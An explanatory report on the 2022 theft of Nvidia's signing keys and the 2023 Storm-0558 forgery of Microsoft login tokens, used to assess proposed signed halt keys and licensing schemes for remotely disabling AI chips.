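# Stolen and leaked vendor signing keys, and what they imply for a remote off-switch on AI chips

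## What are signing keys and halt keys?

A signing key is a secret number that an organization uses to mark software, login tokens or other data as its own. The mark is called a signature, and computers check signatures constantly and automatically. For example, a laptop installs an update because the update's signature is valid, and a mail service opens a mailbox because the login token sent with the request has a valid signature. In the past few years, signing keys held by Nvidia, Microsoft, the Taiwanese hardware maker MSI and others have been stolen or leaked online.

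Researchers who study AI policy have proposed using signatures to control AI chips remotely. Companies train and run the largest AI models on specialized processors, most of which Nvidia designs. If a government or treaty body could switch those processors off remotely, it could stop a training run that looked dangerous or make a smuggled chip worthless to its buyer. The chip would need to distinguish genuine instructions from forged ones, and the usual proposal is to sign them. A halt key is the key used to make that signature, and whoever holds it can stop AI chips or withhold the permission they need to run. No one has publicly documented the theft of a halt key for AI chips, and chips that would obey one exist mostly as proposals. The nearest evidence therefore comes from thefts of ordinary signing keys.

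### How a signature is made and checked

The owner generates a matching pair of keys, keeps the signing key secret, and gives the public key to everyone who will need to check signatures. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature was made with the signing key, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the signing key from the public key.

To sign a file, a computer first computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, which changes completely if even one character of the file changes. It then combines the hash with the signing key to produce another number, the signature. The verifier (the device or service receiving the file) recomputes the hash from the file and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the hash.

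A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in wide use, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public numbers are 33 and 3, the secret number is 7, and the hash of a file is 4. The owner raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A verifier raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the verifier accepts the file. If someone had altered the file on the way, its hash might have been 5, and the check would have failed.

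An outsider who knows 33 and 3 can find the secret 7 only by splitting 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11, which takes a second. But real RSA uses numbers of about 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor. Chip designers often prefer a different scheme, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), because its circuits can be tiny. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) cites a verifier with under 9,000 logic gates. ECDSA uses different mathematics, but the public and secret halves of its key have the same roles as in RSA.

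This calculation does not depend on who performs it. A thief who copies the 7 and signs the same file also gets 16, so no expert can tell the thief's signature from the owner's by examining it. Copying a key also leaves the original where it was, so the owner may not notice for months. Recognizing a forgery takes evidence from outside the signature. For instance, if the owner logs every signing operation, the log will have no entry for the forgery.

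### Certificates, fuses and the rest of the machinery

A public key is just a number, so it doesn't show which company it belongs to. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named organization, and it carries an expiry date. The signer is usually a certificate authority, a company that checks identities. Makers of operating systems and browsers install the authorities' public keys in advance so that their software can check certificates. A thief who steals a signing key can therefore sign under the name on its certificate.

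Revocation means telling verifiers to stop accepting a key or certificate before it expires. It works only on verifiers that receive the instruction and act on it. Key rotation means replacing a signing key with a new one, either on a schedule or after a compromise. This limits how long a stolen key stays useful, provided that verifiers also stop accepting the old one. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that holds a key and signs with it internally. An intruder who gains control of the module's inputs can still use it to sign things but cannot extract the key.

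The most important verifier inside a chip is secure boot. When the chip powers on, it runs a small piece of permanently built-in code. That code checks the maker's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. The maker creates that signature with its firmware key. Nvidia's H100, a data-center processor launched in 2022, works this way. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes the H100's product brief, which describes a separate security component that checks the firmware before the processor may boot, blocks a return to older versions and supports key revocation.

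Much of this depends on fuses, which are bits that can be set once and never reset. A maker can use them to store a public key or to record the lowest firmware version that the chip will still accept. Setting another fuse permanently raises that minimum, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old version with a known vulnerability. The maker also cannot undo a mistake, and each chip has a limited number of fuses. Petrie guesses that a chip like the H100 might have tens or hundreds of unused bits left.

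### Three ways to halt a chip

Under a stop-command design, chips run by default and stop when they receive a validly signed order. This is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", but it is the design engineers have published least about. The order would have to name the chips it covers. It would also need a serial number or random value, so that nobody could record an old order and replay it later. The chip would check the signature against a public key in its fuses or firmware and, if the signature is valid, shut down its computing units.

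A stop order works only if it reaches the chip. Petrie rejects the approach because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown location, physically shielded and not connected to the internet. Smugglers could block the order by leaving a network cable unplugged.

Under the license design, a chip runs only while it holds a recent signed permission, called a license. This works like a dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of the handle. To halt a chip, the authority stops issuing it licenses. Disconnecting the chip from the network doesn't help a smuggler, because the chip's last license then expires.

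Petrie, building on an earlier proposal called Offline Licensing, sets out the steps for a version that runs in firmware. A license is a small file that states which chip it is for, how many clock cycles the chip may run, and a license number. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which at 1.7 billion cycles a second comes to just under a week. After secure boot, the chip searches its memory for a license and checks four things:

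- the device number in the license matches its own;
- the license number is higher than that of any license it has used before;
- the allowance is a sensible figure;
- the signature fits the regulator's public key.

If all four hold, the chip stores the license number in memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite, adds the allowance to a meter and begins work. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another license.

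A tougher version would build the check into the silicon. Petrie's later design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authorizer, who signs a license valid only for that number. The block verifies the license and adds to its own allowance, which starts from zero every time the chip powers on. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly half a percent of an H100's transistors. With this redundancy, someone with a laboratory and a stolen chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding logic.

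Licensing disables smuggled chips, but it also puts honest owners at risk, because their chips stop too if licenses stop arriving for any reason. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. A chip also need not stop completely when its license lapses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in which a chip without a valid license drops to 1 percent of its performance.

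A signature from a halt key takes computing power away under the stop-command design and grants it under the license design, so a thief would gain nearly opposite powers from the two kinds of key.

**Signed firmware.** The remaining route uses mechanisms chips already have. The maker writes firmware that contains a restriction, signs it with the firmware key, and raises the minimum version so that owners cannot reinstall an older one. Secure boot then accepts the restricted version like any other update. Petrie's 2024 proposal would install a licensing scheme this way. He estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. He thought the job would probably be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia introduced in 2021, since the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of workload.

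On this route, the regulator's public key would sit inside the firmware file, where only the maker's signature would protect it from alteration. Anyone with the firmware key could therefore sign a version that replaces the regulator's key, leaves out the license check, or (though Petrie does not discuss this) stops the chip from computing at all. In that sense the firmware key ranks above the halt key, and it already exists, whether or not any government adopts a halt key.

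The firmware key alone does not give its holder access to the chips. Somebody still has to install the update, and for chips already sold that is normally the owner. Petrie suggests a regulation that compels owners to install it, or a rule that makes the warranty or favorable treatment under export rules conditional on installing it.

### What exists today

No maker is publicly known to sell an AI chip with a halt key, and Nvidia denies that its chips have one. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia said its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such controls would be a gift to hackers. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported the statement on August 7, 2025. This is Nvidia's own claim about its products, though it fits with the engineering literature. Nvidia rejected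 hardware that could disable a processor without the user's knowledge and consent, but it endorsed software patches that users knowingly accept. Its denial is therefore compatible with holding a firmware key, as any maker that uses secure boot must.

In April 2026, Ansari rated off-switches built into hardware as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Remote disablement got the same technical rating but a worse political one, "speculative", because many states would not accept that a foreign authority could turn off their computers. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which is closely related to licensing, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. Petrie's estimate of a few months concerns a different opponent, because he doesn't claim that his firmware version would withstand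 people who attack the hardware directly. He inferred from a product brief that the H100 could support this version, without access to the chip's internal design.

Two relevant bills are before Congress, but both do less than their names suggest. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. It covers AI models, not chips. According to Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Anadolu Agency reports that this includes being able to refuse new requests, cut off users or reduce a model's computing power.

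The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these means after certain incidents, for example if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended behavior caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency notes that the department would get neither access to developers' servers nor a universal switch. The order would be a legal command to the company, with no signature for a chip to check, so the bill as described would not give the government a halt key. As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

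The Chip Security Act does concern chips and is much closer to becoming law, but it targets smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require that advanced chips sent abroad carry a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Neither account mentions a duty to disable anything. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said that the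 last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on December 3, 2026 to put the bill into the annual defense package, with changes they described as minimal. Congress had yet to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

Nvidia acted first, although an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, as Eastland recalls. On November 30, with its chief executive due before Congress that week, the company announced that "neoclouds" (firms that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center processors, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead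 of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*.

Fleet Intelligence is a program on the customer's server that reads data from the processors and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes its access as read-only. Nvidia has not explained exactly how location checks will work in an audit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's earlier tracking software estimated position partly from network delay. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away.

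The software also supports attestation on the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation confirms that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. The chip signs a report about itself with its own key, and the company receiving the report verifies the signature. In a halt order, the chip is the one that verifies. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) lists what Nvidia left open, including the start date, which chip generations the requirement covers and the consequences for a provider that refuses.

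A tracking system could become part of a halt system. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. Region locking would require a firmware or hardware change in addition to tracking, and Nvidia has announced no such change.

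## What did the thieves of Nvidia's certificates gain in 2022?

Any chip maker that uses secure boot has to protect a firmware key for as long as its chips are in use, so Nvidia's record with its other keys is relevant. According to Vumetric's *Nvidia’s Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022), the criminal group Lapsus$ attacked Nvidia on February 23, 2022. Within two weeks, two of the keys Nvidia had used to sign Windows software were public, and strangers were signing malware with them.

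No one has shown that the attackers worked for a government. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacking incidents, received no evidence that Lapsus$ had ties to a state. Its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) put the group at eight to ten known members, some of them juveniles, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. The Board found that Lapsus$ and similar groups persuaded support staff to reset passwords, bought stolen logins, paid insiders, and hijacked phone numbers to intercept one-time codes. They also exploited known software flaws, but the researchers the Board consulted saw no use of previously unknown ones. The Board presented these as the groups' general methods, not as an account of the Nvidia break-in.

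Lapsus$ claimed the attack on February 26 and, by its own account, had copied more than a terabyte of data. It also complained that Nvidia had hacked back and encrypted the machine holding the stolen files. Two days later it released "part one" of the data. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* put the public portion at 20 gigabytes, about 2 percent of the claimed total. Nvidia said it expected no disruption to its business and had no evidence of ransomware on its systems.

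The released files were valuable even without any keys. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, published on March 3, listed the source code for Nvidia's drivers, including those for data-center and AI processors, along with internal test and simulation files. The leak also included configuration files for two chip generations that Nvidia had not yet launched. One was Hopper, which includes the H100, the chip on which Petrie based his licensing estimates.

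### The demand to remove the mining limiter

SemiAnalysis reports that Lapsus$ first asked for a payment, then made a more unusual demand concerning Lite Hash Rate, a limiter Nvidia had introduced in February 2021. The limiter halved the speed at which the new RTX 3060 graphics card could mine Ethereum and similar cryptocurrencies, and Nvidia later extended it to all its gaming processors. Miners had been causing shortages, and Nvidia wanted to make the cards less attractive to them and more affordable for gamers.

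Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to remove the limiter. In a message quoted by Sophos, a security company, the group said "we want nvidia to push an update for all 30 series firmware" that would remove every such limit, and threatened to leak a folder of hardware designs otherwise. On March 1 it added a demand, according to Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak*. Nvidia had to commit by Friday to making all its current and future drivers open source, or the group would publish Nvidia's chip designs. Nvidia refused to remove the limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees.

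TechPowerUp (2022) reported that by February 28 the group was also offering its own bypass of the limiter for several RTX 30 series processors. SemiAnalysis says the group used the stolen source code to rebuild the driver without the limits and sold it for $10, then raised the price to $1,000,000. SemiAnalysis does not mention anyone testing the product.

The dispute over Nvidia's mining limiter is the part of the episode that most resembles the halt-key problem. Nvidia had sold chips that mined cryptocurrency more slowly than the hardware allowed. Some buyers resented this, and Sophos describes a year-long dispute in which one commenter asked why the limiter did not violate antitrust law. Thieves who got into Nvidia's files then bargained with the company over the restriction and offered a bypass for sale. A license requirement on AI chips would create a similar market for bypasses, with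 customers who could pay far more than a home miner.

Lapsus$ wanted to free chips from a restriction, and did not threaten to impose one on anybody else's chips, for example by slowing down cards that Nvidia had left unlimited. The episode therefore supports the worry that thieves would help owners escape a halt system, and gives much less support to the worry that they would use one against a rival. Even the first point needs some caution, because the group's motives are unclear. The Board noted that researchers disagree about what motivated Lapsus$, with profit, notoriety, amusement and ideology all plausible. The group was also selling a bypass, so it had commercial reasons to present itself as being on the miners' side.

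### Two expired certificates

The damage came from the leaked signing keys for two Nvidia certificates. Press reports described the certificates themselves as stolen, but certificates are public. VeriSign, a certificate authority, had issued both. HotHardware reports that they were valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018, so both had expired years before the theft. Just before the weekend of March 5, the security researcher Bill Demirkapi pointed out that Windows would still accept them for signing drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that another researcher, Florian Roth, posted links to signed malware a few hours later.

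The samples were on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning by many antivirus programs. Threatpost listed Mimikatz, which extracts stored passwords from a computer, and Cobalt Strike components and other programs that give an intruder remote access. One sample was a Windows driver. These uploads prove that somebody used Nvidia's keys to sign malicious files. They do not show how many computers the files infected, or whether a particular sample came from a criminal or a researcher testing the leak.

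Drivers were the most serious concern. A driver is software that Windows uses to operate a device, and many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code there can interfere with almost everything else on the machine, including antivirus software. The Board found that attackers in its wider study had used stolen certificates to sign malicious kernel drivers that disabled security tools. It said only that those certificates came from "another targeted entity", so the finding shows how such keys can be used but does not establish that anyone used Nvidia's this way.

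Lapsus$ also gave up exclusive use of the keys by publishing them. Anyone who downloaded the files could sign as Nvidia, and defenders knew which certificates to look for, so a thief who wanted to use a key undetected would have kept it secret.

### Why Windows still accepted them

If a signature stopped counting when its certificate expired, drivers that people had used for years would stop working. The usual solution is a trusted timestamp, a second signature from an independent service that records when the software was signed. A driver signed and timestamped in 2013 remains valid after its certificate expires in 2014, but a forgery made with that certificate in 2022 fails because the service will not backdate the timestamp.

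Microsoft used a different test for older kernel drivers. Since version 1607 of Windows 10, released in 2016, Windows has in principle refused new kernel drivers unless Microsoft itself has signed them through its developer portal. Before that, it relied on a system called cross-signing. A certificate authority issued a certificate to the driver's maker, the maker signed its own drivers, and Microsoft vouched for the authority. Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* still permits cross-signed drivers if any one of these conditions holds:

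- the owner upgraded the PC to version 1607 from an earlier release of Windows;
- Secure Boot, the PC's check on the software it starts with, is off;
- the maker's certificate was "issued prior to July 29th 2015 that chains to a supported cross-signed CA", where CA means certificate authority.

The third condition depends on when the authority issued the certificate, regardless of when somebody signed with it. A certificate issued in 2011 will always meet it, so a thief in 2022 did not need to fake a date.

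Microsoft (2016) said it made the exception so that makers would not have to re-sign existing drivers. But without timestamps, Windows cannot distinguish a genuine driver that Nvidia signed in 2013 from a malicious one that a stranger signed in 2022.

Accounts of the timestamp rule differ. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that Windows required a timestamp only for certificates issued after July 29, 2015. The *Driver Signing Policy* does not mention timestamps. Under stricter guidance quoted by OSR (2015), a firm that specializes in Windows drivers, a driver without a timestamp, signed under a certificate that expired after July 29, 2015, would work on Windows 10 only until the certificate's expiry date. Under that rule, Nvidia's second certificate would have been useless for new drivers after 2018.

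Demirkapi's statement and press reports from 2022 indicate that Windows was more lenient than this guidance. The first certificate was clearly issued early enough to be permitted. The published validity periods give only the year for the second, so they do not show whether it met the third condition. On an upgraded PC, or one with Secure Boot off, the issue date would not have mattered.

None of these exceptions covers ordinary programs such as Mimikatz. For those, an expired Nvidia signature was less useful, though it could make a file look familiar to an administrator or to a security tool that was more lenient with signed software.

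### How long the old trust lasted

Defenders could search for the certificates directly, and Roth published queries for finding samples signed with them on VirusTotal. Companies could also write their own rules to make Windows block certain Nvidia drivers. According to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*, this required advanced technical knowledge that most home users lacked.

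Microsoft could have revoked the certificates for everyone, but Windows Central explained that this would also have caused problems for legitimate Nvidia drivers. Nvidia customers' graphics cards would have stopped working properly. It is unclear whether Microsoft ever blocked these two certificates specifically.

The general exception lasted another four years. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026), who works at Microsoft, announced that the company would stop trusting cross-signed drivers by default, starting with the April 2026 update. Microsoft had ended the cross-signing program in 2021 and all its certificates had expired, but Windows still trusted them in some circumstances. Waxman wrote that the program had required driver makers to protect their own signing keys, which had led to abuse and theft. Microsoft now tests and signs the drivers itself, so the system's security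 depends on one company's keys instead of those of many vendors.

The April update did not end the old trust immediately, either. It covers Windows Server 2025 and Windows 11 from version 24H2 onward, but not Windows 10. On a covered machine, Windows first runs in an evaluation mode for at least 100 hours of use and several restarts, recording old drivers but still loading them. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, the count returns to zero if an old driver outside the permitted list loads during this period. A malicious driver signed with a leaked Nvidia key could therefore load during evaluation and, by doing so, delay Windows from blocking it.

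Microsoft also keeps a list of reputable old drivers and publishers that remain exempt. If an exemption covered everything signed under one of the leaked certificates, it would cover the thieves' drivers too. Microsoft did not say in its announcement whether Nvidia is on the list.

All this happened even though Microsoft can update the verifier over the internet. Deciding to stop trusting old signatures was slow because honest customers still depended on them. A government that wanted to revoke a compromised halt key would face the same conflict if working chips still relied on permissions signed with that key.

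### No evidence that the firmware key leaked

The leaked keys are no use for signing firmware. Windows verifies drivers, but the processor's own secure boot checks firmware against a different key, so it would reject altered firmware signed with a leaked key. The Windows exception would also be of little use against large AI data centers, because most of their servers run Linux.

There is no evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the firmware key, and the group's behavior gives some reason to think it had not. It demanded that Nvidia issue firmware without the mining limiter, when a thief with the firmware key could have signed such firmware and sold it. But the group might have made this demand even if it had the key, because an official update would have reached far more cards than a file from a criminal group. It would also have been a public victory, and the group seems to have enjoyed those.

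The published inventories do not show whether the thieves took a firmware key. SemiAnalysis lists none among the stolen material, but its list also omits the Windows certificates, which were in the leak. If HotHardware's figures are right, about 98 percent of the data the group claimed to have was still unpublished in early March.

SemiAnalysis reports that the group claimed to hold all the details of Falcon, the control and security processor inside Nvidia's chips, and TechPowerUp listed firmware source code among the stolen files. Neither would let a thief sign anything. Source code describes how a chip checks a signature, and publishing that method does no harm if the check is well designed. But the code helps an attacker find any flaw in the check, and a flaw can let altered firmware run without a key.

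Nvidia may have kept its firmware key in a hardware security module, where someone copying files could not get it, though this is conjecture. At least some copies of the Windows keys evidently lacked that protection. Their certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Nvidia still had usable copies of both keys where an intruder could take them.

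## How did one stolen Microsoft key open mail at 22 organizations?

Lapsus$ published Nvidia's keys within two weeks of the break-in. In 2023 another group used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which it had kept secret, to forge login tokens and read the email of American officials who worked on relations with China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (March 20, 2024) gives the fullest public account.

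Microsoft named the group Storm-0558 and has tracked it as Antique Typhoon since August 2024. In *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), Microsoft said with moderate confidence that the group operated from China and noted that its working hours matched an office day there. The Board described it as an espionage group affiliated with the Chinese government. The group has been active since about 2000, and Google connected at least one entity tied to it with the 2009 break-in at Google and the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA.

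Between mid-May and late June 2023, Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organizations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China; and Congressman Don Bacon. Victims outside the United States included four government bodies and four educational institutions.

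Microsoft (2023) counted about 25 organizations in its first disclosure on July 11. It dated the first access to May 15, but the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier. Logs were normally kept for 30 days, and Microsoft started looking about a month after May 15, so logs of any earlier access may already have been deleted.

### How a consumer key opened enterprise mail

When someone signs in to Microsoft mail, a separate login service checks the password and issues a signed token, a short piece of data that names the user and the system that issued it. The mail service verifies the signature with a public key and opens the mailbox of the user the token names. A thief with the signing key can therefore write a token for any user without a password or any contact with the login service.

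Microsoft runs one login system for consumers and another, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), for companies and governments. Each system has its own signing keys, which Microsoft said should be valid only for that system. Storm-0558 had a consumer key, which should have given it access only to personal mailboxes.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how that separation failed. Verifiers download the public keys they should trust from lists Microsoft publishes online. In September 2018 Microsoft introduced a combined list of consumer and enterprise keys for applications that served both kinds of user. A verifier using the combined list had to check both that the signature matched a key on the list and that the key was valid for that kind of account.

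Microsoft described the second check in its documentation. But the software library that it gave developers performed only the first. In 2022 Microsoft's own mail developers switched to the combined list, assumed that the library did both checks, and did not add the missing one. After that, the attack worked as follows:

1. Storm-0558 wrote a token of the enterprise kind that named, for example, a State Department employee.
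2. It signed the token on its own computers with the stolen consumer key.
3. It presented the token to Outlook Web Access, the version of Microsoft's mail service that runs in a browser.
4. The mail service found the matching consumer public key on the combined list and verified the signature, which was mathematically correct.
5. The service did not check whether a consumer key could vouch for an enterprise account, and it let the group in.

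According to *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, the entries in the list had a field naming the issuer, which the missing check could have used, and Microsoft advised developers to compare that field with the issuer named in the token. Microsoft added this comparison to its library in July 2023, after the attack.

A second flaw made the access easier to keep. After a forged token got the group into Outlook Web Access, the group could ask the service for a token for Exchange Online. Microsoft found that the group could then present that token to the same service to get a new one. Some of the tokens the group used to read mail therefore came from Microsoft's own systems.

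Wiz concluded that the stolen key could have produced tokens for SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and outside applications with a "login with Microsoft" button, as well as for email. Microsoft saw forged tokens only in its two mail services, and it told the Board that the group seemed to have limited its targets to reduce the risk of detection. However, Wiz pointed out that most application owners don't keep logs detailed enough to show a forged token, so the lack of reports from other applications is weak evidence that they weren't attacked.

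A halt system shared by several authorities could have the same kind of flaw. Suppose several governments joined a licensing scheme and each chip stored a list of their public keys. If a chip checked that a signature was valid, but not whether the government that signed had authority over that chip, it would accept orders or permissions from any of them. Someone who stole one country's halt key could then use it on another country's chips. This is conjecture, since no such scheme exists, and Petrie's firmware design avoids the problem by having a single regulator. But Microsoft had designed its two login systems to be separate, and its own developers accidentally removed the separation four years after the company introduced the combined list.

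### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft issued the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Wiz found that the key's certificate expired on April 4, 2021, yet the key was still on the published list in late June 2023. As with Nvidia's certificates, verifiers kept accepting signatures after the expiry date.

Microsoft described the key as inactive, meaning its login service no longer signed tokens with it. But the key was still on the list of keys that verifiers trusted, so they would accept tokens that a thief signed with it on a private computer.

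Microsoft told the Board that it had postponed removing the key because of unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. The Board also found a broader failure in how Microsoft rotated its keys. The company had designed the consumer login system more than 20 years earlier, and staff replaced its signing keys infrequently and by hand. The newer enterprise system rotated its keys automatically, and Microsoft intended to bring that technology to the consumer system but had not done so when the attack began.

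Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual rotation process. The Board did not name the outage or explain what went wrong. In general, rotation is risky because the steps have to happen in the right order. The operator must publish the new public key before signing anything with the new signing key, and must keep the old public key published until the last tokens signed with the old signing key have expired. Verifiers reject tokens signed with a key they don't know, so a mistake in the order can lock out legitimate users.

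When Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys, it removed one cause of outages but accepted the risk of keeping old keys active. It had no system that alerted staff when an active key was getting old. The Board concluded that the 2016 key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it, or created an alert for aging keys.

The operator of a halt key would also be tempted to put off rotating it, and the temptation would be stronger under a license design. If the authority botched a rotation, chips would reject its new licenses and stop when their old ones ran out, which takes just under a week in Petrie's example. This false halt, a shutdown that the legitimate authority did not order, could affect every honest owner at once. An old key causes no visible trouble until somebody steals it, so an operator who has been through one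 failed rotation has a strong reason to delay the next.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On June 15, 2023, the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi".

The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to Exchange Online mailboxes. Staff had used the log to list the applications that normally opened the department's mailboxes, and the rule raised an alert when the pattern changed. The department could see this log only because it paid for Microsoft's more expensive G5 license, which few if any of the other victims had. Using the data also took a lot of work. State's staff drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, and the Board heard that few organizations analyzed the log in detail.

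The alerts could have had an innocent cause, and the rule had produced false alarms before. State treated them as a moderate-level event, investigated, and called Microsoft on Friday, June 16. By June 19 it had identified six compromised accounts, including those of staff supporting the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing. It later found seven more.

Other victims had much less evidence to work with. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that someone had accessed the department's mail, and initially dated the access to June 21. Logs that Microsoft provided later showed access on June 6. Commerce could not fully examine the earlier period itself because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the premium license. According to TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, the company later announced that it would extend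 its logging to customers for free.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to reproduce the attack. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, but it could imitate the later steps, and it concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. The forgery was invisible at login because no password was tried, but a customer with the right log could still find traces of the mail being read.

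For the first ten days of the investigation, Microsoft wrongly assumed that Storm-0558 was stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on victims' devices. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices from British victims, which turned out to be useless.

Microsoft compared the credentials Storm-0558 was using in Exchange Online with its logs and found no matching enterprise tokens. Analysts first suspected that the group had an enterprise signing key, then discovered that the signatures came from a consumer key. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so investigators could find the group's other logins by searching for that combination. The search would probably have been harder if the group had stolen the correct enterprise key, because each forged token would have carried the expected signature.

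Some of Microsoft's competitors could have caught the forgeries sooner. After the 2009 attacks, Google rebuilt its login system to rely as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so it can recognize a token it never issued even if the signature is valid. The Board said this kind of check would have stopped Microsoft's system from accepting tokens that Microsoft had not issued. The verifier must consult the issuer's records, which is easy for a mail service but not for a chip that has been cut off from the network.

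### How Microsoft canceled the key

Accounts of when Microsoft canceled the key disagree. The Board dates the cancellation to June 24, two days before, by its own account, Microsoft understood that the group was forging tokens. It does not explain how that could be. It cites Microsoft's analysis among its sources for the date, but the steps that Microsoft lists there start later:

- On June 26 Outlook Web Access stopped renewing tokens in the way that the group had exploited.
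- On June 27 it stopped accepting tokens signed with the stolen key.
- On June 29 Microsoft finished replacing the key and revoked every consumer signing key that had been valid at the time of the attack.
- On July 3 it blocked the stolen key for all affected consumer accounts, so that tokens issued earlier would stop working.

The outside evidence fits Microsoft's dates better than the Board's. Wiz found from archived copies of the published list that the old public key disappeared between June 27 and July 5. The Board may have been describing an earlier, partial step. Either way, the response took less than three weeks from the State Department's call to the last block, and diagnosis took most of the first ten days.

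Microsoft could act this quickly because it ran both the login service and the mail services that checked the tokens. It could remove the key from its list and set its services to reject it, without customers installing anything. Cancelling the key also did little harm to honest users, because anyone whose token stopped working could log in again to get a new one. The owner of an old graphics card can't get a new driver signature so easily, which is why Windows kept trusting old Nvidia signatures for years.

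Canceling the key also helped the investigation. Microsoft's login service was not signing anything with the key, so any new token signed with it had to come from the attackers. Microsoft watched Storm-0558 try and fail to produce working tokens, then turn to phishing to regain access to mailboxes.

Even so, canceling the key centrally could leave some access open. Some applications keep their own copy of the public keys and would keep accepting the stolen key until they refreshed that copy, which Microsoft advises doing at least once a day. Wiz also warned that an intruder already inside a customer's application could have left a backdoor or created separate access keys, which would still work after the signing key was canceled.

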